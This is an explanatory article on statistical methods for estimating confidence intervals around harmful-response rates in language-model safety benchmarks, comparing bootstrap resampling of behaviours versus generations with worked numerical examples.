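# Choosing what to resample when estimating uncertainty in harmful-response rates of language models

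## Harmful rates, repeated generations and the bootstrap

Safety benchmarks for language models measure how often a model gives a harmful answer to a harmful request. Developers and researchers use this percentage, called the harmful rate, to compare models. Because the rate is computed from a limited number of trials, it has some error, which analysts usually state as a confidence interval, often using a resampling method called the bootstrap. Benchmark data have several layers that can be resampled: the requests, the wordings that put each request to the model, and the model's responses. The choice of what to resample can change the width of the interval by a factor of two or more.

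### From a harmful request to a rate

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) describes a pipeline that is a good standard case. It starts from a behaviour, meaning one harmful thing a model should not do, such as writing a personalised email to persuade a named voter that a party is stuffing ballot boxes. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, 400 of them purely textual. The prompt is the exact text that the tested model receives. One behaviour can have many prompts, since attack methods reword a request to try to get past a refusal. The model then writes a response, or generation. A judge, which is a second model or a classifier, compares the generation with the behaviour and returns 1 for harmful or 0 for not harmful. The harmful rate is the share of 1s, averaged over behaviours.

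To save computation, Mazeika and colleagues assume that the tested model decodes greedily, so the same prompt always gives the same response and a second generation would add no information. Most people who use a chatbot, however, use a model that samples its responses.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides the scores by a number called the temperature, turns the results into probabilities and draws a token at random. Suppose the token that opens a refusal scores 2 points higher than the token that opens a compliant answer, and no other token is likely to be drawn. At temperature 1, the compliant opening comes up about 12% of the time, which is 1/(1 + e²). At temperature 0.5, this falls to about 2%, and as the temperature nears zero the chance approaches zero,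 which is the greedy case. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so one early draw can determine whether the model refuses or answers in full.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 compliant answers in its 20 runs. Greedy decoding did not remove the variation entirely, probably because of floating-point arithmetic on the graphics chips. Qwen 2.5 7B returned identical text in all five greedy runs for only 17.6% of prompts. The judge also added some noise, assigning mixed labels for 9 of the 154 Qwen prompts whose five greedy responses matched byte for byte.

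Benchmarks still tend to run each prompt once. For example, *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, a 2026 study of judge prompts on HarmBench, uses one generation per behaviour. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* describes this habit as treating a stochastic system as a deterministic function.

It is more accurate to give each behaviour i a probability pᵢ that a new generation for it is labelled "harmful". A single run shows only a 0 or a 1 for each behaviour, and some behaviours that score 0 probably have a small positive pᵢ. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful queries harmfully when it gave one greedy response to each, but 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 sampled responses.

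### The bootstrap

Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979 to estimate the error of statistics that have no convenient error formula. Ideally, we would measure how much a statistic varies by collecting new data many times and recomputing the statistic each time. That is usually impractical, so the bootstrap treats the observed data as the population and draws new datasets from it. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) gives the following procedure for a simple average.

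1. Take the n observations and draw n of them at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others drop out.
2. Compute the statistic on this resample.
3. Repeat many times. Hesterberg considers 1,000 resamples adequate for rough work and recommends 10,000 or more where accuracy matters.
4. Take the standard deviation of the resampled statistics as the bootstrap standard error, and the range of their middle 95% as the 95% percentile interval.

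In his worked example, a student timed the commercials in ten half-hours of basic cable television and found an average of 9.21 minutes. The middle 95% of the resampled averages ran from 8.38 to 9.99 minutes. The resampled averages centre on 9.21 whatever the true average is, so they can show only how far off the estimate might be, and drawing more of them cannot improve it.

*A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation* (Efron and Gong, 1983) opens with the average, which doesn't need the bootstrap because the textbook formula (the standard deviation divided by √n) already gives its standard error. The bootstrap is more general, since the same steps work for a ranking of six models or any other statistic that a program can recompute. For a harmful rate, the formula and the bootstrap give nearly the same standard error, so simple arithmetic can show what a given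 bootstrap will produce.

The estimand is the exact quantity that the analyst wants the interval to contain. Coverage is how often intervals built by a given method contain it; a 95% method should succeed in 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole exercise. In small samples, percentile intervals contain the estimand less often than they should, partly because the bootstrap standard error of an average is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). The shortfall is about 5% for the ten half-hours of television and about 0.1% for 400 behaviours.

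Coverage is defined only for a given estimand, and a harmful rate has at least two plausible ones. One is the average of pᵢ over the behaviours on the list. The other is the average over all behaviours of the same kind, including unlisted ones. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls this wider pool a "question universe".

Hesterberg's general advice is to resample in the way the data arose. When a benchmark has several generations per behaviour, the analyst still has to choose the resampling unit, which is the item drawn in step 1. A behaviour bootstrap draws whole behaviours, each with all its generations. A within-behaviour bootstrap keeps every behaviour and redraws only its generations. A two-stage bootstrap draws behaviours and then redraws generations within each one. If a benchmark contains families of related prompts, the unit can also be the family.

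### The variance of a harmful rate

Let a benchmark have n behaviours with k generations each, and let yᵢⱼ be the judge's label, 0 or 1, for generation j of behaviour i. The estimator averages the labels within each behaviour and then across behaviours:

p̂ᵢ = (yᵢ₁ + … + yᵢₖ) / k

harmful rate = (p̂₁ + … + p̂ₙ) / n

The measured harmful-response rate can change if the list contains different behaviours or if the model generates new responses to the same behaviours. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of variation by writing each score as the mean score for its question (here, a behaviour) plus a random part that averages to zero. By the law of total variance, the variance of the scores equals the variance of the question means plus the average variance of the random part.

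Apply it to p̂ᵢ, with the behaviour drawn at random from the wider pool. Once the behaviour is fixed, the k labels are independent draws with mean pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so their average has mean pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k. The conditional mean pᵢ differs from behaviour to behaviour, and the variance of pᵢ is the between-behaviour variance, B. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the generation variance, W. A single p̂ᵢ therefore has variance B + W/k, and the average of n independent ones has

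variance of the harmful rate = (B + W/k) / n

Adding behaviours shrinks both terms, but adding generations per behaviour shrinks only the second. If the list of behaviours stays fixed, B does not contribute to the sampling error, which leaves only W/(nk).

The derivation makes two independence assumptions. Behaviours must be chosen independently, which fails when a benchmark includes several variants of one request. Generations must also be independent given the behaviour, and Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that caching by a model provider would violate this assumption. Noise from the judge needs no extra term as long as the judge labels each generation afresh, because the noise is then part of W.

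The same split has several names in the literature. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the part due to the questions "data noise" and the part due to the answers "prediction noise", while Zhou and colleagues call them "epistemic" and "aleatoric".

Zhou and colleagues estimate W without bias by averaging k/(k − 1) × p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) over the behaviours. They then estimate B by subtracting W/k from the observed variance of the p̂ᵢ, because the p̂ᵢ vary more than the true probabilities do. The estimate of W requires at least two generations per behaviour, since the formula divides by k − 1.

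The intraclass correlation expresses the split as one number:

intraclass correlation = B / (B + W)

The intraclass correlation runs from 0, where every behaviour has the same chance of harm and all the variation comes from the draws, to 1, where every behaviour is either always harmful or never harmful. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, borrowed the measure from psychometrics and medical research. They ran AI agents up to 64 times per question and found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of multi-step tasks. Zhou and colleagues ran each of 99 programming problems five times and found a median of 0.744. Both results are for correct answers, so they are only a rough guide to harmful ones.

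For yes/no labels, B + W = μ(1 − μ), where μ is the harmful rate in the pool, however the probabilities are spread across behaviours. When k = 1, two models with the same rate therefore have the same standard error for new behaviours, even if one is perfectly consistent on each behaviour and the other is erratic on all of them. Only their standard errors for a fixed list of behaviours differ.

### A small invented benchmark

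An example with known true probabilities makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Model A is tested on 400 behaviours, the number of textual behaviours in HarmBench, and these fall into three groups.

| Number of behaviours | Chance of a harmful generation, p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 |

The true harmful rate is (60 × 0.5 + 40 × 1)/400 = 17.5%. The between-behaviour variance is the average squared distance of p from 0.175:

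B = (300 × 0.175² + 60 × 0.325² + 40 × 0.825²) / 400 = 0.1069

The generation variance comes entirely from the 60 wavering behaviours:

W = 60 × 0.25 / 400 = 0.0375

B and W add up to 0.1444, which is 0.175 × 0.825 as it should be. The intraclass correlation is 0.74, so this benchmark is fairly polarised. Miller considers a contrasting case where the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case B is 1/12 and W is 1/6, which gives an intraclass correlation of one third, and a second generation per question cuts the variance by a third. For Model A, a second generation would cut the variance by 13%.

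Treating repeated generations as independent trials also gives the wrong standard error, and the intraclass correlation helps to measure by how much. With five generations per behaviour, Model A has 2,000 labels, and pooling them this way gives a standard error of 0.85 points. The formula gives 1.69 points for new behaviours and 0.43 for the same ones, so the pooled figure is about half the first and twice the second. Zhou and colleagues measured almost the same errors on their programming problems, where, at the median, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set.

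Now take the common design, one generation per behaviour. Suppose that the 400 behaviours mirror the wider pool from which they came. The standard error of the harmful rate as an estimate for new behaviours of the same kind is

√((0.1069 + 0.0375) / 400) = 1.90 percentage points

If the 400 behaviours stay as they are and only the generations change, it is

√(0.0375 / 400) = 0.97 percentage points

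The second figure measures how far one run's rate typically is from the long-run average on the same list. Two separate runs typically differ by more, 1.37 points, because both contain this error. For an observed rate of 17.5%, the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) is 13.8% to 21.2% with the first standard error and 15.6% to 19.4% with the second.

The two intervals are not interchangeable. Intervals of the narrower width would contain the rate for new behaviours only about 68% of the time. Intervals of the wider width would contain the long-run rate on the fixed list more than 99.9% of the time, far above their nominal coverage. Both standard errors are calculated correctly from the same 400 labels for the same model. The smaller one belongs with the 17.5% if the claim is about Model A's rate of harmful responses on the fixed list, and the larger one if the claim is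 about requests of this kind in general.

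## The case for resampling behaviours

Most people who read a harmful-response rate want to know how the model responds to requests in general. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot, for example, expects its users to type requests that resemble the 400 textual requests in HarmBench but are not identical to them. The listed behaviours are therefore examples, and a different set would have given a somewhat different rate. An interval for these readers has to show how much the rate depends on the choice of behaviours, so the behaviour is the natural thing to resample.

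### The super-population

Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an imagined, infinite "super-population" of questions. A model's average score over that population reflects its underlying skill, while its score on the benchmark also reflects luck in the choice of questions. Anthropic adds that conclusions that allow for this luck should generally also hold on a new benchmark with the same spread of difficulty.

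Repeated runs cannot measure how much a score depends on which questions were chosen. Wang imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Each model always gives the same answers, so an interval that reflects only reruns has zero width and the second model looks certain to be better. But a different 100 questions would typically move either score by about 5, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence. A safety benchmark that uses greedy decoding is close to this situation.

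Wang accepts a fixed list only in special cases, such as a driving theory test whose questions are public. Harmful requests do not fit that exception well. A developer could train the model to refuse only the 400 requests on the list, which would bring the harmful rate on that list to zero but make the model no safer when requests were worded differently.

According to NIST's *New Report* (2026), evaluators often treat benchmark questions as representative of a larger set to draw broader conclusions about a model. NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not across the wider pool. If an analyst publishes only the difference on the benchmark's questions, readers can easily assume that it also holds across the wider pool.

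### Miller's recommendations

Miller first recommends computing the standard error with the textbook formula, which gives the 1.90 points for Model A with one generation per behaviour. He notes that OpenAI's evaluation software bootstraps the standard error instead, which he considers unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. The two methods differ only in how they calculate the standard error, since both treat the question as the unit.

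The formula needs many independent questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, and reports that bootstrap intervals also perform poorly on them.

To reduce the standard error without writing new questions, Miller recommends generating several answers to each question and using their average as the question's score. More generations help little once W/k is far below B. For Model A, the standard error falls from 1.90 points with one generation to 1.69 with five, and no number of generations can bring it below 1.63. For multiple-choice tests, he recommends using the probability that the model assigns to the correct option instead of generating answers. That rarely helps with harmful responses, because the judge needs a full response to label.

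He advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers. In his example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and the rest become 0. This removes the generation variance but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The average can also shift. A behaviour that draws a harmful response 40% of the time may score 0 at temperature zero, which hides a risk to users at normal temperatures.

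### Keeping a behaviour's generations together

With k generations per behaviour, the behaviour bootstrap works as follows.

1. Average the k labels of each behaviour to get p̂ᵢ.
2. Draw n behaviours at random with replacement. A behaviour that comes up twice counts twice, and brings all k of its generations each time.
3. Average the p̂ᵢ of the drawn behaviours and record the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the recorded rates as the interval.

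Resampling behaviours gives an interval that accounts for generation noise, even though it doesn't resample the generations themselves. The variance of the p̂ᵢ already includes W/k, so resampling them reproduces the variance (B + W/k)/n without separate estimates of B and W.

Resampling from a single list of all the labels gives the same standard error as the pooled method, 0.85 points for Model A, which is half the correct 1.69. The pooled method treats five answers to one request as if they were answers to five different requests. For 340 of Model A's 400 behaviours, the second to fifth generations are certain to repeat the first label, so they carry no information about other requests.

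The size of the error follows from the variance formula. Dividing the correct variance, (B + W/k)/n, by the pooled variance, (B + W)/(nk), gives

correct variance / pooled variance = 1 + (k − 1) × intraclass correlation

For Model A with k = 5 this is 1 + 4 × 0.74 = 3.96, so the pooled standard error is too small by a factor of 1.99. The error grows as generations accumulate:

| Generations per behaviour | Correct standard error (points) | Pooled standard error (points) | Coverage of the pooled 95% interval |
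|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 95% |
| 5 | 1.69 | 0.85 | 68% |
| 20 | 1.65 | 0.42 | 39% |
| 100 | 1.64 | 0.19 | 18% |

An analyst with computing time to spare could shrink the pooled interval to almost nothing without testing a single new behaviour.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) resample whole entries in *PersistBench*, a safety benchmark for chatbots that remember facts about a user between conversations. Each entry pairs a set of stored memories with a new query. In the two safety categories, a response fails if an irrelevant memory distorts it or if it defers to the user's stored beliefs when the question calls for an objective answer. They generate three responses to each of these entries and count the entry as failed if any of them fails. When their bootstrap draws an entry, it takes all of that entry's responses, because responses to the same prompt are likely to fail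 in the same way.

Llama 3.3 70B failed 17.5% of the 200 entries on irrelevant memories, and 1,000 bootstrap resamples gave an interval of 12.0% to 23.0%. Miller's formula also applies, because the three responses to each entry are combined into a single pass or fail, and it gives 12.2% to 22.8%. The similarity of the two intervals supports his view that the bootstrap is often optional.

### Comparing two models on the same behaviours

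Suppose Model B is identical to Model A except that the 60 wavering behaviours yield harmful responses 40% of the time instead of 50%. Its true harmful rate is (60 × 0.4 + 40)/400 = 16%, 1.5 points lower than Model A's. With one generation per behaviour, Model B's standard error is 1.83 points. If the two rates came from separate lists of behaviours, their variances would add and the difference would have a standard error of √(1.90² + 1.83²) = 2.64 points, which is too large to detect a 1.5-point difference reliably.

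But both models answered the same requests. If the list happens to contain many behaviours that easily draw harmful responses, both rates rise and most of the rise cancels in the difference. To preserve this cancellation, each bootstrap resample must use one list of behaviours for both models, compute both rates on it and record the difference. Drawing a separate list for each model would give the 2.64 points again.

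Miller gives the variance of the paired difference. In the notation used here it is

variance of the difference = (B_A + B_B − 2 Cov(p_A, p_B) + W_A/k + W_B/k) / n

The covariance term, Cov(p_A, p_B), is large when the same behaviours tend to draw harmful responses from both models. The generation variances have no such term because, once the behaviour is fixed, the random draws of one model are independent of the other's. For Models A and B the covariance is 0.1020, so the first three terms come to

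0.1069 + 0.0984 − 2 × 0.1020 = 0.0013

Pairing removes more than 99% of the between-behaviour variance. The remaining variance is nearly all generation noise (0.0375 + 0.0360 = 0.0735 at k = 1), which more generations can reduce. The last column of the table below gives the number of behaviours needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size at the 5% significance level, calculated with another of Miller's formulas.

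| Generations per behaviour | Unpaired standard error (points) | Paired standard error (points) | Behaviours needed to detect 1.5 points (paired) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64 | 1.37 | about 2,610 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 0.63 | about 560 |
| 20 | 2.29 | 0.35 | about 170 |

With one generation per behaviour, the typical 95% interval for the paired difference runs from −1.2 to 4.2 points. This includes zero, so we can't tell which model is safer. With five generations, the interval runs from 0.3 to 2.7. Without pairing, even 20 generations barely narrow the interval, because most of the variance comes from differences between behaviours. Wang describes the same pattern for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, their scores must differ by 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired test with one answer per problem. Either pairing or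 averaging over many answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Models A and B are very similar, so comparing them overstates how much pairing usually helps. Their single-generation scores have a correlation of 0.73, whereas Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular evaluations. At a correlation of 0.3, the paired standard error with one generation would be 2.21 points. That is still lower than the unpaired standard error of 2.64 and requires no extra data, but the reduction is much smaller than for models A and B.

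When each model has one label per behaviour, the comparison comes down to counting disagreements. Let b be the number of behaviours on which only Model A was harmful, and c the number on which only Model B was. The difference in rates is (b − c)/n, and its variance is

((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n

The expected counts are b = 60 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 18 and c = 60 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12. They give a difference of 6/400, or 1.5 points, and a standard error of 1.37 points, as before.

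McNemar's test (1947) uses the same two counts. It checks whether a split as uneven as 18 to 12 would be surprising if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c) = 36/30 = 1.2, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Wang shows that this kind of test and a bootstrap over questions give practically the same answer. The test's variance is slightly larger because it omits the (b − c)² term, on the assumption that there is no true difference. *FutureBench* (2026), which measures how often models adopt false answers from a supplied text, reports exact McNemar tests and intervals from 5,000 resamples of its items for the same comparisons.

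In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use a one-sided version of the test to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. Storing part of Llama 3.1 8B's working memory at lower precision cut its accuracy by 0.79 points over about 25,000 questions. The paired test gave a p-value of 0.00002, which is clear evidence of a real loss. Kübler and colleagues estimate that ignoring the pairing would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2 for typical compressed models.

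McNemar's test takes only one yes-or-no label from each model for each behaviour. When there are several generations per behaviour, the paired bootstrap or Miller's formula can use the differences between the models' p̂ᵢ.

### Hand-picked behaviours

The obvious weak point of the super-population argument is that nobody drew the behaviours at random. Benchmark authors write requests, borrow them from earlier datasets and discard the ones that do not suit their purpose. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 27.0% used convenience sampling, taking items that were readily available, and only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling for any part of their data. Kübler and colleagues concede that the examples in a benchmark are "potentially hand curated" but still model them as independent random draws.

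PersistBench shows how much selecting entries can change a failure rate. Pulipaka and colleagues state that their bootstrap assumes independent entries from a common distribution. But they made the entries by searching for combinations of memories and queries that caused three target models to fail, then validated the top entries on other models and kept those that made these models fail too. For irrelevant memories, validation and the removal of near-duplicates cut 875 candidates to 251, and human review cut these to 204. In a check on five models, validation raised the average failure rate by about 15 points. The published intervals for this category extend at most about 7 points either side of the rate, so this one step moved the average by more than an interval's full width.

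Defenders of the behaviour bootstrap can drop the claim that the behaviours were randomly sampled and still use the interval to measure how sensitive the result is to the choice of behaviours. Each resample of 400 behaviours leaves out about 147 of them and counts others more than once. If Model A's rate exceeds Model B's in nearly every resample, the result does not depend on a few behaviours that the authors might easily have left out. This check is also useful for a hand-picked list, perhaps more than for a random sample.

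Several benchmarks describe their intervals roughly this way. *BountyBench* (2025), which tests AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, presents its interval as the range of success rates to expect if someone resampled the benchmark from the same underlying distribution. *PaintBench* (2026), which tests image editing, holds its list of tasks fixed and estimates how much the average would shift with different problems for those tasks. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) limits its claim further, to variability given the data it used, and excludes other datasets and prompt families.

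This reply changes the population from harmful requests as users send them to the behaviours that the authors would list if they made another list in the same way. The interval shows how much such lists would differ from one another, but it leaves out any bias they share, and adding more behaviours cannot fix that bias. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) demonstrates this by selecting the responses participants had rejected about twice as often as it selected the others, then analysing the sample as if it were random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the coverage of the 95% intervals fell well below 95%.

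The same thing would happen to Model A. Suppose the three groups of behaviours occur in the wider pool in the same proportions as in the invented benchmark, but the authors are twice as likely to include a behaviour that can draw a harmful response as one that cannot. Model A's expected rate on their list is then 28%, while its rate in the pool is 17.5%. With 400 behaviours, the interval is typically 23.6% to 32.4%. With 4,000, it typically narrows to 26.6% to 29.4%, but its centre is still about 10.5 percentage points above the pool rate.

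Comparisons between models may be less affected, because a bias that affects both models partly cancels. In this example, Model A is still worse than Model B, though the gap grows from 1.5 points to 2.4. The bias is less likely to cancel when researchers use a model's own failures to choose the behaviours. Llama 4 Maverick was one of the three models that guided PersistBench's search for entries on irrelevant memories, and it is also one of the 18 models the benchmark compares. Its failure rate of 59.0% may be higher, relative to the others, than it would be on entries chosen without it. Resampling the entries cannot detect this, because every resample comes from the same selected list.

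## The case for keeping the behaviours fixed and resampling generations

An interval for the listed behaviours alone avoids the selection problem, because it doesn't extend to behaviours outside the list. It doesn't require imagining a larger pool from which the behaviours were drawn, and the model's responses are random draws whenever the software samples tokens. With the list fixed, only the W/(nk) part of the variance remains. Zhou and colleagues faced this choice with their programming problems, which were the newest public ones on the practice site LeetCode. They call the set "a census of one window rather than a random draw" and treat the super-population reading as an idealisation, so they report results under both readings.

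A claim about a fixed list is also easier to check. Indeed's *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that an evaluator can send a model the same input again, whereas a patient can't be made to develop a disease a second time. A long rerun of the same 400 behaviours would show whether the interval contained the true rate. The wider pool of behaviours exists only in theory, so it can't be checked this way. The paper still resamples inputs, but on the stated assumption that they are a sample and not the full population.

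### When the list is what matters

Suppose a regulator names a list of 400 behaviours and allows a harmful rate of at most 20% on it. Model A scores 17.5% with five generations per behaviour. Keeping the list fixed and resampling generations gives a 95% interval of 16.7% to 18.3%, so Model A passes comfortably. Resampling behaviours gives 14.2% to 20.8%, which leaves the result in doubt only because the interval allows for behaviours that aren't on the regulator's list.

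If the regulator plans to repeat the test with one generation per behaviour, the developer needs a prediction interval, which shows where that single result might fall. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) studied these intervals on benchmarks of reasoning about compass directions. The error in the developer's average adds to the noise in the new run, so the variance is W/n × (1 + 1/k). For Model A this gives a standard error of 1.06 points and an interval of 15.4% to 19.6%, which is still below the limit.

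A developer comparing two versions of a model may also care only about the list, perhaps because it contains the failures that the new version was meant to fix. The choice of resampling unit often matters less in such a comparison. With five generations per behaviour, the difference between Models A and B has a standard error of 0.61 points on the fixed list and 0.63 for new behaviours, because pairing has removed most of the between-behaviour variance. The gap widens with more generations, and at 100 per behaviour the standard errors are 0.14 and 0.22 points.

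Some hazards are few enough to list completely. A government's list of controlled pathogens, for example, has a definite length, and a benchmark with one behaviour for each entry leaves nothing to generalise to. Survey statisticians handle the cases in between with a finite-population correction. If the n behaviours are a random sample from N in total, the variance of the harmful rate is approximately

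((1 − n/N) × B + W/k) / n

When N is very large, this is the variance for new behaviours. When N equals n, the first term is zero and only generation noise remains. If Model A's 400 behaviours came from a known set of 500, its standard error with five generations would be 0.85 points, compared with 1.69 for an unlimited pool and 0.43 for those 400 behaviours alone.

NIST calls the estimand for the fixed list "benchmark accuracy" and the one for the wider pool "generalized accuracy". It warns that the textbook standard error makes intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide. An analyst who always uses the wider interval to be safe may therefore miss real changes on the list.

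### The within-behaviour bootstrap

The within-behaviour bootstrap works as follows.

1. For each behaviour, draw k labels with replacement from its k stored labels.
2. Average the drawn labels within each behaviour, then average across all n behaviours.
3. Record the result, repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the recorded rates.

A behaviour whose labels all agree contributes the same value to every resample, so all the variation comes from behaviours with mixed labels. With five generations each, about 56 of Model A's 60 wavering behaviours would show mixed labels. The other four would have matching labels by chance, and the bootstrap would treat them as perfectly consistent.

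This makes the interval too narrow on average. Redrawing labels for behaviour i gives its average a variance of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/k, while the true variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k. The average of p̂ᵢ² over repeated experiments is pᵢ² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k, so

average of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) = pᵢ − pᵢ² − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) × (k − 1)/k

The bootstrap variance is therefore, on average, (k − 1)/k times the correct variance, so the standard error is too small, at about √((k − 1)/k) times its correct value. For Model A, the effect is as follows:

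| Generations per behaviour | Correct standard error (points) | Bootstrap standard error (points) | Shortfall | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0 | 100% | no usable interval |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 29% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 11% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 5% | 94% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 3% | 94% |

Adding behaviours does not correct the shortfall in the bootstrap standard error, because the same shortfall applies to each behaviour. Hesterberg describes a survey of welfare cheating that staff at the UK's Department of Work and Pensions wanted to bootstrap. It had two people in each stratum, or subgroup, so the bootstrap standard error would have been too small by a factor of √(1/2), however many strata there were. In a benchmark, each behaviour corresponds to a stratum, and its generations correspond to the people in that stratum.

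Multiplying the bootstrap standard error by √(k/(k − 1)) corrects it. This factor is 1.12 for five generations and 1.41 for two. Alternatively, the analyst can draw k − 1 labels per behaviour in step 1 instead of k, which raises the bootstrap variance by exactly the missing factor. A plain harmful rate doesn't require resampling, because dividing the unbiased estimate of W by nk gives the same variance. All of these methods need at least two generations per behaviour.

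### Error bars on fixed problems

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (April 2026) uses this kind of interval for a capability benchmark. The benchmark has 99 questions about real biological datasets, such as which organ a set of cells came from. Human experts solved 76 of them. Claude models attempted each problem five times, and the captions of both accuracy charts describe the error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". If Anthropic used the bootstrap without a correction, the bars are about 11% too short even for these problems.

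The published results let us estimate how much longer the error bars would be for new problems. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 23.5% of its attempts at the 23 hard problems (27 out of 115). Of the problems it solved at least once, it solved 44% four or five times and another 44% only once or twice. These figures are only consistent with four problems in each of those groups, one problem solved three times and 14 never solved. Depending on the exact counts, the standard error is between 2.0 and 2.9 percentage points for the same 23 problems and between 6.7 and 8.0 points for new problems of the same kind.

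The shorter error bars are right for a chart of how Claude did on these 99 problems. But Anthropic also concludes that Claude's scientific capabilities in biology are improving rapidly, which is a claim about more than these problems. Opus 4.6's error bar would need to be more than twice as long if its score were used to measure ability on hard problems in general.

The confidence intervals for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 difficult command-line tasks for AI agents, reflect variation between runs. Wang calls them incorrect because they leave out the noise from the choice of tasks. The objection is sound if readers take a Terminal-Bench score as a measure of command-line skill, as most of them probably do. But variation between runs is the right thing to measure for a claim about those particular tasks.

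Even then, Wang's other criticism applies, which is that measuring the spread of overall scores across several runs of a benchmark discards what the labels show about each question. Wang says some evaluators, including Terminal-Bench, do this. In his example of 100 questions, five runs and answers that are right half the time, the variance estimated from the five overall scores is itself about 500 times as variable as the one estimated question by question. The first estimate is typically off by about 70% and the second by about 3%. Blackwell and colleagues also build their intervals from overall scores. They use the t-distribution, which allows for having few runs but makes the interval about 40% wider when there are five.

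### A Bayesian alternative

*Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also holds the prompts fixed, but it replaces resampling with a separate probability distribution for each prompt. The probability that a prompt produces a given response starts with a Beta(α, β) prior, a flexible distribution over values from 0 to 1. If r of k generations show that response, the updated distribution is Beta(α + r, β + k − r). To get an interval, the analyst draws one probability per prompt from these updated distributions, computes the statistic of interest, and repeats this thousands of times. Unlike the bootstrap, this method leaves some uncertainty about a prompt even when all its generations get the same label.

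With greedy decoding, GPT-4o mini refused 98 of the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. With 50 sampled responses to each prompt, the most likely number of prompts with a refusal probability above 95% was 94, and at least one prompt was almost never refused. A developer working through a fixed list of hazards would probably find these results more useful than the average refusal rate, because they reveal prompts that the model only occasionally fails to refuse.

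However, part of the drop from 98 to 94 may only reflect limited data. Longjohn and colleagues give each prompt a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which favours probabilities near 0 or 1. Under this prior, there is still a 30% chance that the true refusal probability is below 95% after ten refusals out of ten, and about a 2% chance after 50 out of 50. These chances add up over 98 prompts. Even if the model had refused 98 prompts every time and the other two never, the most likely count would have been 96.

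The prior is a bigger problem when estimating an average harmful rate. Its mean is one half, so it pulls each behaviour's estimate towards 50%, and the resulting errors don't cancel on a list where most behaviours are never harmful. For Model A, five generations per behaviour would give an estimated rate of about 22.9%, compared with a true rate of 17.5%. Fifty would give 18.1%, with a typical 95% interval of 17.8% to 18.4%, which still excludes the true rate. A longer list would not reduce this error, just as it would not reduce the bootstrap's bias. A prior centred near the observed harmful rate would remove most of the error.

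Longjohn and colleagues also save computation by choosing which prompt to run next based on how much another response should reduce uncertainty. In a comparison of two models' answers to 80 dialogue prompts, this reduced uncertainty faster than running the prompts in order. The approach suits polarised lists such as Model A's, where extra generations help most on the 60 behaviours that get mixed results.

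### Mistaking the list for the pool

The main danger of a fixed-list interval is that readers will apply it to requests in general. A simulation by cstorm125 (2026), in *Benchmaxxing Series*, shows how much this can overstate precision. The simulated model always answers 42% of 4,000 questions correctly and 28% incorrectly, and its chance of answering each of the rest correctly is between 0.2 and 0.8. After eight runs, resampling questions gives an interval of about ±1.6 points around the model's accuracy, while resampling runs gives about ±0.8.

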